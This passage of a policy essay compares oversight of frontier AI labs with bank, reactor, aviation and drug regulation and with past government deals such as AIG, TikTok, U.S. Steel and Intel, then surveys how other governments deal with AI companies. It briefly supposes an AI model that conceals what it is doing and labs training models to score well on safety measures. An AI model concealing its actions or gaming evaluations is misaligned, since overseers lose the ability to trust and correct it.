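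Boeing didn't do this with the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. To make the plane handle like older 737s, Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by itself based on readings from a single sensor. False readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

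Congressional investigators concluded that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety. According to their preliminary findings, quoted by Good Morning America, this diminished "the focus on MCAS as a 'new system'" and let Boeing avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. The final report of the 18-month inquiry also found that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The report blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Transportation Committee, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

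The committee's Democratic majority wrote that report. Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, denied that the certification system was broken but conceded that it could be improved. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Congress kept delegation but tightened it with a December 2020 law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gives the FAA more control over which of their employees may act on the agency's behalf.

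The FAA had the legal power to demand everything it needed to know about MCAS, but it didn't know what to ask because Boeing had described a dangerous new feature as a minor one. An AI regulator could easily have the same problem. Anthropic's promise of early access covers only models that matter for national security, and Anthropic will usually know before anyone else which models those are. An agency of 30 people will have to rely on the labs for much of the testing. It can reduce the risk by choosing which results to check and by sometimes testing a model that the company considers unremarkable.

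### Medicines and the burden of proof

A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it for a particular use. The company designs and pays for the studies, which it has to get through in order. It starts with laboratory and animal tests, then notifies the FDA, which has 30 days to object before the first human trial. That trial usually involves a few dozen people and is mainly meant to detect dangerous side effects. The next has up to several hundred patients and gives a first idea of whether the drug works, and the last may have thousands.

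The company can meet FDA staff before the first human trial, before the large final trials and before it applies for approval, to discuss what evidence would be convincing. For some trials, the FDA and the company can agree in writing on the design, and the FDA can later set that agreement aside only in limited circumstances, such as when an important new scientific question about safety arises. After the company applies, FDA scientists go through its data, often redoing its analyses, and inspectors may visit the hospitals that ran the trials.

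The FDA and drug companies negotiate a lot over individual products, but a company can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it, so it has every reason to answer the agency's questions. In the United States, a frontier AI company can release a model by default, and a government that wants more evidence has to persuade it to wait or find a legal power to stop it. Requiring approval before release would probably help officials learn more than a better-worded testing agreement would.

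*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that approval would suit frontier AI because developers build their models in similar stages, at which a regulator could set checkpoints. It also predicts that developers would share safety information more freely if it helped them win certification. The first claim is now weaker than the second, because the longer reasoning that Caputo described can improve a model's results after the training stage that a checkpoint would cover. A developer can also change a model, or the tools it works with, soon after approval, whereas a pill stays the same.

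Approval can miss risks even when the product stays the same. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people who took it. The FDA's standard review takes about ten months, compared with the 30 days that the June order allows for a frontier model.

### How frontier AI compares

| | Large banks | Reactors | Airliners | Medicines | Frontier AI |
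|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | Eight of global importance, and thousands of smaller banks | A couple of dozen, with about 55 plants | Boeing and Airbus make most large ones | Hundreds | About a dozen at most |
| Speed of change | Months for a bank's finances, but hours for a run | Decades | Several years for a new model | Often ten years or more for a new drug | Weeks or months |
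| Agreed measures of safety | Capital and liquidity ratios | Limits on temperature, pressure and radiation | Maximum failure rates for critical systems | Controlled trials | None that the government and all the labs accept |
| Legal access | Examiners can demand records and work on site | Inspectors work at every plant | Full access, but company staff do many of the checks | The company has to submit its trial data | Mostly by consent at federal level |
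| Power to stop | Officials can limit a bank's business or close it | The NRC can order a shutdown | The FAA can ground a fleet | The FDA can halt a trial or refuse approval | Export controls, but no licence to withdraw |
| Appeal | Within the agency, and to the courts against formal orders | To a licensing board, then the courts | To an independent safety board in some cases, then the courts | Within the FDA, then the courts | To the courts against an order, but nothing against an informal request |

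The small number of AI companies makes them easier to supervise. The NRC needs more than a hundred resident inspectors to have two at every plant, while a couple of dozen people could cover the leading labs. Congress could also provide legal access, the power to halt operations and a right of appeal. The speed of AI development is harder to change, but bank supervisors face a similar problem, because a bank can fail in two days even if its weaknesses took years to build up.

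### Nobody agrees what a safe model is

An NRC inspector who finds that a cooling pump delivers too little water can cite the minimum flow in the plant's licence. The owner may dispute the measurement, but not the need for enough cooling. An official who finds that an AI model sometimes conceals what it is doing has no such number to cite. The lab can reply that the behaviour is rare, that the test was unrealistic or that a rival's model is worse, and the two sides then have to settle how much the behaviour matters.

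This is the best reason to think dealings with frontier labs would look like negotiation even under a strong statute. The June order against Fable 5 had legal force, but that didn't help either side judge how dangerous the jailbreak was.

But the older industries didn't always have agreed measures when their laws began. Congress first required drug companies to show that new medicines were safe in 1938, after a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent had killed more than a hundred people. It didn't require well-controlled studies of whether the drugs worked until 1962. Regulators and companies developed much of the present system after 1938. They could do so partly because the FDA was collecting evidence on every new drug.

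Agreed measures can also be wrong. Examiners judged Silicon Valley Bank partly by how much of its funding came from "core" deposits, which usually stay put. By that measure the bank looked stable, but its deposits were mostly large, uninsured and held by companies that talked to the same investors. An early measure for AI could also mislead officials, particularly if labs train their models to do well on it. Even a flawed measure would give officials from different agencies a shared basis for debate.

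### When the regulator wants the product

Governments are big customers in the other four industries too. The Pentagon buys aircraft from Boeing, Medicare pays for medicines, and the Treasury relies on large banks to buy and resell its debt. But the agency that judges whether a product is safe, such as the FAA or the FDA, generally isn't the one that needs it.

Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power, regulated it, and made the country's nuclear weapons. Critics argued that an agency whose success depended on building reactors couldn't be trusted to slow their construction. In 1974 Congress broke up the commission and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

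American policy on frontier AI combines the roles again, because the NSA both picks the models for early review and gets help from Anthropic's engineers with its own cyber operations. The danger and the benefit also come from the same ability, which isn't true of a bank's bad loans or a drug's side effects. The NSA has most reason to worry about a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers, and also most wants to use it. An agency in that position may approve a model too readily, or favour its supplier over a competing lab.

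Congress could separate the roles again, for example by giving a civilian agency such as CAISI the final decision on safety and leaving the NSA to advise it. But many of the officials best able to judge a model's hacking ability work for the NSA, and CAISI would have to hire or borrow them before it could disagree with the NSA on technical grounds.

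## Where have governments already governed by deal?

The US government has made deals with individual companies for more than a century, and several are old enough that their results are known. Some relied on a detailed statute, while others relied mostly on pressure, as much of the government's bargaining with frontier AI companies does now.

### The rescue of AIG

On 16 September 2008 the insurer AIG was hours from running out of cash. It had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities, and when credit agencies lowered its rating, its trading partners demanded billions of dollars that it didn't have. Private banks had declined to lend it the money. The Federal Reserve offered a loan of up to $85 billion, at an initial interest rate above 11%. In return AIG had to pledge its assets as security, replace its chief executive and give the government 79.9% of its stock. The board had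 a few hours to decide and accepted that evening.

Without a deal, AIG faced bankruptcy. The government also stood to lose, because AIG's collapse might have brought down banks that relied on its protection. But officials had let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail the day before, so AIG's directors had good reason to believe the government might let AIG fail too.

The government's position weakened once it owned most of the company. AIG needed more money, and within two months officials had cut the interest rate. Their total commitment eventually reached $182 billion. The government couldn't leave, which is the company's position in Vernon's obsolescing bargain. AIG repaid the money, and when the Treasury sold its last shares in December 2012, the public was about $23 billion ahead.

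The Federal Reserve had relied on a 1932 law that let it make emergency loans but didn't mention taking ownership of the borrower. Starr International, a large shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive, sued. In 2015 a judge agreed that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand the stock, but awarded nothing, because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. Two years later an appeals court threw out even that finding, ruling that any claim belonged to AIG, which had chosen not to sue.

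### Regulation by deal

The law professors Steven Davidoff and David Zaring named this way of governing "regulation by deal" in a 2009 article of that title. Davidoff's *Puzzled by the government's response to the financial crisis?* (2008), a summary written during the crisis, describes a team of investment bankers pushing the limits of the government's legal authority through improvised deals. The results were not very coherent. In a passage quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the two professors explain that dealmakers often care less about consistency than about finishing one transaction and moving to the next.

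Davidoff and Zaring thought the law still gave these deals some structure. Eric Posner disagreed in *Davidoff & Zaring on the government's response to the financial crisis* (The Volokh Conspiracy), writing that he and Adrian Vermeule saw legal "black and gray holes" that officials exploited. The AIG stake supports Posner, since nobody stopped it. Lehman may support Davidoff and Zaring. Officials said afterwards that they did not rescue it because they had no legal power to lend to a bank without enough security, though critics doubt that this was the real reason.

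After a short period of improvising, the Treasury asked Congress for some $700 billion to spend at its discretion, as Posner and Vermeule recount. The House refused at first, markets fell sharply, and Congress then passed a statute. In *Avoiding Eight-Alarm Fires in the Political Economy of Systemic Risk Management*, Gordon and Muller (2010) argued that officials should have permanent authority for emergency funding, so that they wouldn't have to struggle with the law in the next crisis. Congress instead limited one of the powers officials had used. Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has been able to make emergency loans only through programs open to many borrowers, which rules out another loan like AIG's.

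Ten years after the rescues, Davidoff Solomon and Zaring (2018) worried in *Transactional Administration* that presidents were starting to use deals for ordinary policy. They describe the crisis deals as a way for the government to get around rules that normally bind it, such as the duty to invite public comment or to compensate people whose property it takes. They accept this in an emergency but think its routine use gives the president too much power, because Congress can't easily supervise such deals and outsiders often have no standing to sue. They propose openness, a waiting period before a deal takes effect, and equal treatment for companies in the same position. The White House's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models falls short on openness.

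### Foreign investors and their promises

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, routinely negotiates with individual companies. When a foreign buyer wants an American business, the committee can ask for promises, such as storing customers' data in the United States. Its leverage is the president's legal power to block the sale, or to undo it years later if the companies never asked for approval. Officials put the promises into a written agreement, monitor it, and can fine a company that breaks it. In 2018, T-Mobile, which has a German parent company, made security promises so that it could merge with Sprint. CFIUS later fined it $60 million for failing to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and failing to report it promptly.

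At the end of 2025 the committee was overseeing 234 agreements and sets of conditions, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Officials made 40 site visits that year, about half as many as in 2024. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, notes that some visits uncovered breaches but that the committee doesn't appear to have fined anyone. So giving officials the legal power to inspect and penalize doesn't guarantee that they will use it.

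These agreements also tend to last. In February 2025 the administration said it would stop using open-ended agreements and instead ask for concrete steps that a company could finish by a set date. The committee ended 23 agreements that year, slightly fewer than the year before. At that rate it would need about ten years to end the existing ones, even if it signed no more. The committee has also become less likely to ask for promises, but Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* points out that this started before the announcement. The share of transactions cleared with such conditions fell from about 15% in 2023 to about 8% in 2024.

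### TikTok

TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 without seeking approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The committee opened a review in 2019, and in 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance instead offered to have the American company Oracle store users' data and inspect the software, and to let the government shut the service down. By August 2022 it had submitted a draft agreement of about 90 pages.

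The government rejected the proposed deal, largely because officials didn't think they could tell whether TikTok was complying. The app had about two billion lines of source code, and Oracle expected a review to take three years. Verifying a frontier lab's promises about its model would be even harder in one respect, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code.

In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok or see it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement while he negotiated a deal, which closed in January 2026, more than six years after the review began. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15% of a new American company, other investors took most of the rest, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The law gave the government much more leverage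 over ByteDance, but it didn't end the bargaining, because the president chose when to enforce it.

### The golden share in U.S. Steel

Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel went through the same committee. President Biden blocked the sale in January 2025, and Trump had campaigned on blocking it too. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* (2025) recounts how the companies won Trump over by giving him power over the business. They signed a security agreement, promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028, and gave the government a "golden share", a single share that lets its holder veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh or sending jobs abroad. Trump controls the veto while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments take over afterwards.

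The veto affected a company decision within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but it dropped the plan after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick objected. The government didn't have to sue, because the company knew it would lose.

Nippon Steel has also been spending money. Davis (2026), in *Japan Attempts to Revive an American Industrial Icon*, describes its engineers modernizing a mill outside Pittsburgh that had seemed close to closure two years earlier. It is hard to say how much of this the deal caused, because a company that paid $14.9 billion for steelworks would want to improve them anyway. Holding the veto can also be awkward, since anyone who can stop a plant from closing will get some of the blame when one does. Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, argued that the golden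 share had put Trump in a difficult position.

### AT&T's letter of 1913

From 1907, AT&T, under its president, Theodore Vail, bought many competing independent telephone companies and refused to connect with others. It also bought control of Western Union, its main rival in the telegraph business. The Justice Department sued, and the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, was pressing for the government to own the long-distance lines. On 19 December 1913, an AT&T vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, wrote to the attorney general offering to settle.

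In the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T promised to sell its Western Union stock, let independent companies connect to its long-distance network, and limit its purchases of rivals. According to the Mackinac Center's *When did telecommunications regulation take root?*, the Western Union stock was worth $30 million, and AT&T could still acquire a local system if it sold an equal share of lines. That exception let it give up lines in places it cared little about and strengthen its hold on major markets. If AT&T broke these promises, the government's main remedy was to go back to court.

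Historians and other writers disagree about whether the letter restrained AT&T. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* argues that the company avoided a breakup and a government takeover and "surrendered very little" in return. The Mackinac Center thinks the promise to connect rivals helped AT&T by making them depend on its network. Mueller (2013) lends this view some support in *Universal Service*, arguing that telephones spread quickly because unconnected networks competed to sign up customers. Once a small company could reach everyone through AT&T's lines, it had less reason to help build a second national network.

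Other historians think the letter deterred monopoly better than its reputation suggests, and put much of the blame on Burleson. The government took over the telephone system in August 1918, during the First World War, and Burleson ran it for a year. In 1921 Congress allowed telephone companies to merge if regulators approved, which released AT&T from much of its promise.

Both sides may be partly right. The letter may have slowed AT&T's purchases for a few years and still left it in control of long-distance calls, which gave it power over other phone companies. AT&T dominated the industry until another antitrust settlement, this time supervised by a judge, broke it up in 1984. Kingsbury's letter is a reason for caution when a leading company proposes its own terms. If a frontier lab offers to accept testing or security rules, officials should ask whether smaller labs would find those rules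 harder to meet.

### Chips for China

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, but reversed the decision that summer. Nvidia and its rival AMD then agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

The legal basis was doubtful from the start. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 law on export controls forbids fees for licence applications. Months after the two sides appeared to make the deal in August 2025, the government still hadn't published a rule requiring the payment. According to News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026), Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, has since told members of Congress he informed the administration that the company would not pay, because he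 saw no legal basis for it. So the deal may never have bound Nvidia.

The next deal used a different method, an import tariff. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% cut. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he suggested 15% after Trump asked for 50%, and accepted when Trump settled on 25%. In January 2026 the administration put a 25% tariff on imports of some advanced chips. The tariff applies to H200s bound for China because they are made in Taiwan and pass through the United States on the way. Taxing imports avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, at least on paper.

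Neither side has gained much so far. The Commerce Department has approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200 chips, but sales have been minimal because Beijing also controls the flow of chips into China, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). Washington and one company couldn't settle the matter between themselves because it also needed China's consent.

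The bargaining also undermined the reason for the export controls, because a chip that would help China's military will still help it after Nvidia has paid the government a quarter of the price. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi objected to the 2025 deal, arguing that the controls "aren't bargaining chips".

### A tenth of Intel

Intel was in a weaker position than Nvidia. The government had promised it $8.9 billion in grants, mostly under the CHIPS Act of 2022, but hadn't paid them. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China, then softened his stance after meeting him on August 11. The Commerce Department soon proposed to release the grants in exchange for about 10% of the company.

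*'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents about what happened next. According to Intel's notes of a call, Commerce Department lawyer David Shapiro warned the company not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse but said refusal would have consequences he couldn't predict. He also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. The board recorded that the proposed terms were not attractive, but approved the deal two days later.

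Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. According to Calcalist, Lutnick has said that Tan earlier told him he didn't want the grant money. If that is true, the threat of losing the grants probably mattered less to Intel than the prospect of a hostile president.

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the company's directors and the Commerce Department in April 2026, alleging that the board had given in to extortion. A judge is to hear the case on 10 December. Paisner may face the same obstacle as Starr, because Intel, the company most directly affected, is defending the deal. Laura Taylor-Kale, a former Pentagon official, welcomes the lawsuit. Taylor-Kale (2026) writes in *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground* that Congress has given only a handful of agencies the power to buy shares, and that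 previous governments used laws like the CHIPS Act for grants and loans. But Taylor-Kale thinks public stakes could be useful in industries that matter for defence, and wants Congress to set clear rules for them.

Since then such deals have become common. *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a count of 49 government investments worth $30.8 billion since January 2025. It also describes the government intervening at Nvidia, where it has no announced stake. After Huang stepped down as chief executive in November 2026, Trump and other senior officials lobbied the board to rehire him, and it did. Trump said he had assured the board that if it rehired Huang, his administration wouldn't punish Nvidia for possible violations of export controls or securities laws. Trump's investment accounts had bought Nvidia stock in September. Enforcement of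 the law against a company should not depend on whom it employs.

### When do such deals hold?

| Deal | Time to agree | Government's main leverage | If the company breaks its promise | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Hours | AIG's likely bankruptcy | Lender can seize assets | Until 2012 |
| CFIUS agreements | Usually months | Power to block a sale | Fines | Often no end date |
| U.S. Steel | 18 months, counting Biden's refusal | Power to block the sale | Veto over certain decisions | No end date |
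| AT&T | Months after the lawsuit | Lawsuit and threat of public ownership | Return to court | Largely over by 1921 |
| Nvidia's H200 | Not public | Export licences | Loss of licences | Since December 2025 |
| Intel | 11 days after Trump met Tan | Unpaid grants and political pressure | Little left to break, since Intel has issued the shares | Since August 2025 |

The companies least able to wait settled fastest, as in the 2026 disputes over AI models. AIG had no money, and Intel had to placate an angry president. TikTok's owner could hold out, and that negotiation took longer than most laws take to pass. Officials who want quick agreements with AI companies will therefore get them most easily from those in the weakest bargaining position.

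These deals were closely tailored to each company, which is an advantage over a general rule. One mentioned a steel company's headquarters in Pittsburgh, a detail legislators would not have thought to put in a statute. But tailoring also makes favouritism harder to spot.

Many deals also outlast the reason for them. Two mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, came under government control in September 2008 and were still under it in 2025. AIG is the main exception, perhaps because its deal included a loan to repay and shares to sell. The golden share will probably last, because it continues unless someone acts to end it. A testing agreement with a frontier lab should at least specify when both sides must review it.

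CFIUS is the best evidence that a statute helps. Its officials can enter a company's premises, compare what they find with a written agreement and impose a fine, none of which the government could do under Nvidia's 15% deal. But the TikTok case shows that legal access is little use when officials can't understand what they are inspecting.

A weak legal basis seems to matter most when the company is strong. Nvidia's lawyer could tell the administration that it had no right to the money. Intel's directors had doubts about their deal too, but they handed over the shares. A court may take years to decide whether the government was entitled to them. The most valuable AI companies could probably resist an unlawful demand for some time, as Anthropic has, while a smaller lab might have to give in.

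The cases also differ on whether the deal restrains the company or protects it. CFIUS mostly permits a company to do one thing and then monitors the company. But AT&T got relief from a lawsuit, Intel gained a powerful ally in the government, and Nvidia got a promise of leniency. An agency with few favours to offer is less likely to protect the company it is supposed to monitor. CAISI has few favours to grant, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which also grants Nvidia's export licences and negotiated the government's 10% stake in Intel.

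## How do other governments deal with AI companies?

The US government can regulate and tax the companies it bargains with, and can order them to stop selling a model. Most governments have no frontier company within their borders. Kenya or Chile could ban a released American model, but neither could make the developer hand over an unreleased one for testing. The comparison with diplomacy fits such governments best, because they have to persuade a powerful foreign organization that has few obligations to them.

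### What a state without a leading company can offer

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a June 2026 workshop, describes three sources of leverage for these states. A state may control scarce inputs such as critical minerals or cheap energy, have too many customers for AI companies to ignore, or hold valuable local data. The paper cites Brazil's energy and India's data as examples.

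Some states have other assets. The Gulf states have capital, and the Emirati fund MGX has bought 15% of TikTok's American business and invested in OpenAI. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that no export controls on frontier AI will work without the countries that supply the chip industry. Britain has talent, both at Google DeepMind's London headquarters and in a government team that tests models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that this team has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

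Stanford FSI warns that this kind of leverage may work only once. If a country withholds a mineral to get better terms, its buyers will look for another source, and the next threat will worry them less. A large market is harder to replace, but few countries have enough customers that losing them would matter to a lab.

These governments mostly fear dependence. In debates about AI sovereignty, they talk much more about foreign control, market concentration and who profits from local data than about engineered viruses or rogue AI agents. This complicates any offer Washington might make of assured access to frontier models in return for safety commitments. A government that worries mainly about jobs would value the access but see little reason to spend money on the safeguards. It would also have to trust Washington to keep its side of the bargain.

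### Denmark's ambassador to the technology industry

In 2017 Denmark became the first country to appoint an ambassador to the technology industry. Its foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, argued that the largest technology companies had come to affect Denmark as much as many countries do. The first ambassador, Casper Klynge, was a career diplomat who had served in Indonesia. He worked from Silicon Valley, with staff in Copenhagen and Beijing. He met company leaders, reported home and argued Denmark's case, roughly as an embassy does.

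The clearest result of Denmark's tech ambassador post is that others copied the idea. Britain appointed a technology envoy in San Francisco in 2020, and the European Union opened an office there in 2022. Denmark also launched Tech for Democracy in 2021, which brought governments, companies and civil-society groups together around a voluntary pledge. Cases where a company changed a product because the Danish ambassador asked it to are much harder to find. Denmark has about six million people, and many of its laws for technology companies come from the EU. So the post probably gives Denmark better contacts and earlier warnings, but not much leverage.

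Klynge left in 2020 to run Microsoft's government affairs in Europe. People often move between government and industry, but this move fits poorly with the comparison to diplomacy, because a foreign ministry would be alarmed if its ambassador to France resigned to work for the French government.

### When Washington cut off its allies

The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 treated allies and adversaries alike. It relied partly on a rule meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but it required a licence for access by any foreign person anywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this requirement unprecedented. The law firm also points out that the Commerce Department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count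 as an export.

In early June, after weeks of talks, Anthropic offered the European Union the use of Mythos, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The model was to go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the EU lost access days later when the US government ordered restrictions. Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, as DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reported. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British companies had been testing the model and hospitals had been piloting it, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. US officials partly relented on 26 June, but only American organizations regained access to Mythos 5.

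The US government lifted the controls within three weeks, but the Commerce Department can impose them again. On 1 July the European Commission was still asking Anthropic for Mythos and using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

Many politicians concluded that their countries needed their own AI. French President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models if "overnight, you can just flip the switch". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke of a need to "build out and diversify". The German economist Clemens Fuest called for more European data centres and chip factories, noting that Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure and the United States 75%. Europe would need many years to catch up in infrastructure, and its labs would still have to match American models.

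Ren Ito, a former Japanese diplomat who co-founded the company Sakana AI, thinks most countries shouldn't try to build a national model. In *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US*, Ito (2026) argues that this is a poor investment because a lead in AI can disappear within months. Ito would rather see governments learn to evaluate models themselves and switch easily between several, which would make cutting off any one of them less useful. Sakana is known for combining existing models, so Ito has a commercial interest in this advice. Following it would protect a country well in a dispute with one company, as the EU's use of an OpenAI model shows, but less well against the US government, which could restrict every American model at once. The alternatives would then be Chinese models or weaker European ones.

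The controls also hurt the United States. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* describes them as wrecking the administration's plan to spread American AI around the world. Stanford FSI's point about leverage that works only once applies to Washington too, because its allies have started to prepare for the next time. But they haven't stopped working with the United States. In the week before the controls ended, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply chains for AI.

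### Executives at the G7 table

Three days after the order, the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large industrial democracies, met in Évian, France. On the last day, 17 June, they had a working lunch with AI executives. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis attended, along with the heads of smaller companies from the other member countries. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) lists these companies as Cohere, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. All except Sakana AI later signed the Paris Call.

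The seating and ceremony resembled diplomacy. Altman and Hassabis sat on either side of President Trump, and Amodei sat next to Macron. According to Axios' *New global order* (2026), Altman also met one-to-one with many of the leaders, who repeatedly told him they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners. Macron posed with several executives in front of a French flag, each executive in the chair a visiting president or prime minister would normally use.

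The executives privately asked governments to take more responsibility. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," Altman told them. He proposed an international forum to agree on testing standards, and Hassabis wanted an American-led standards body. Amodei urged democracies to "resist the temptation to splinter".

The Policy Center for the New South calls the companies "quasi-diplomatic players". This is more accurate than Axios's conclusion that they are now "the equivalent of nation-states", because while Amodei was sitting among heads of government, an order from one of them was keeping his company's best models offline. Altman also told the leaders that OpenAI would follow American law.

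The leaders most wanted access to advanced American models, which the executives couldn't give them. According to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*, allied officials raised a "trusted partners" scheme, mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, that would open these models to selected countries or companies. Bitter (2026) reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the leaders did agree to share data and impartial evaluations and to develop common methods for assessing models. However, a country would still need permission to test a model before it could contribute an evaluation.

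### Britain's memoranda

Britain has signed separate memorandums of understanding with three leading labs. The first was the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (February 2025). Anthropic and the government agreed to explore how AI could help people use public services online and to continue their joint research through the AI Security Institute (AISI). Britain would also draw on Anthropic's data about how people use its models at work.

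The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July, is broader and vaguer. It raises the possibility of using AI in justice, defence and education, investing in data centres, and setting up a programme to share technical information with AISI. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), from December, is the most specific of the three. In it, Google DeepMind promises AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models and gives British scientists priority access to its scientific tools, such as AlphaGenome. The memorandum runs for 36 months.

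None of the three is legally binding. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* makes this point about the OpenAI memorandum, and suggests that a company may hope for more lenient treatment if regulators depend on its tools. Kirkwood (2025), in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*, objects that Britain talks about sovereignty while building American products into its public services, and fears that it could trade away future AI legislation. Kirkwood also cites a government source who said that a similar arrangement with Google Cloud did not go out to public tender because no money was changing hands. That reason is weak, because a supplier that starts by providing its services for free has an advantage when the government later starts paying.

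Britain still has no law requiring companies to let AISI test their models. But Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has refused to rule one out, and in October was preparing to say in a speech that the labs couldn't be left to regulate themselves.

At first, the voluntary approach gave AISI the access it wanted. Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that AISI was getting early access to recent core models from all three companies, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Then, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, although American testers had seen it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model.

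Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked American labs to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure that American models were secure before the companies shared them with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies."

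Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House's intervention also explains why AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1. This is possible, but ITPro could not confirm a reason, and AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only a week before ITPro's report. If Washington had already asked every lab to withhold models from AISI, OpenAI presumably either hadn't received the request or had ignored it.

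Access resumed after 17 days. Butcher, citing The Telegraph, credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. Britain had memoranda with all three labs, including a promise of priority access, but still had to settle the matter with the White House. A lab will usually break a non-binding promise to Britain if the US government asks, because the US government can harm the lab far more than Britain can.

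Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can't take early access for granted and should also do work that doesn't depend on it. They suggest, for example, helping British testing firms become trusted suppliers and supporting research on verifying what AI systems do. Other governments still seem to find the British model attractive. The Australian Government (2026) published its own memorandum with Anthropic in April.

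### What developers want from countries

AI companies also seek out governments as customers. OpenAI does this through a programme called OpenAI for Countries. Leicht's *The Future of AI Export Deals* sorts the programme's agreements into three types. Some provide enough computing power to train and run models for almost any purpose, as in the United Arab Emirates. Others provide less computing power, for particular uses. Stargate UK, for instance, was to have the equivalent of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, partly for public services. The rest mostly adapt existing software to local needs.

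Leicht, who wrote before the June controls, describes three parties with different aims:

| Party | What it wants | What it wants to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Long-lasting customers and good relations with their governments | Competing on price with similar models |
| Importing government | A reliable supply of AI | Dependence on one company or on Washington |
| US government | More of the world using American AI, and some credit for it | Countries choosing Chinese systems |

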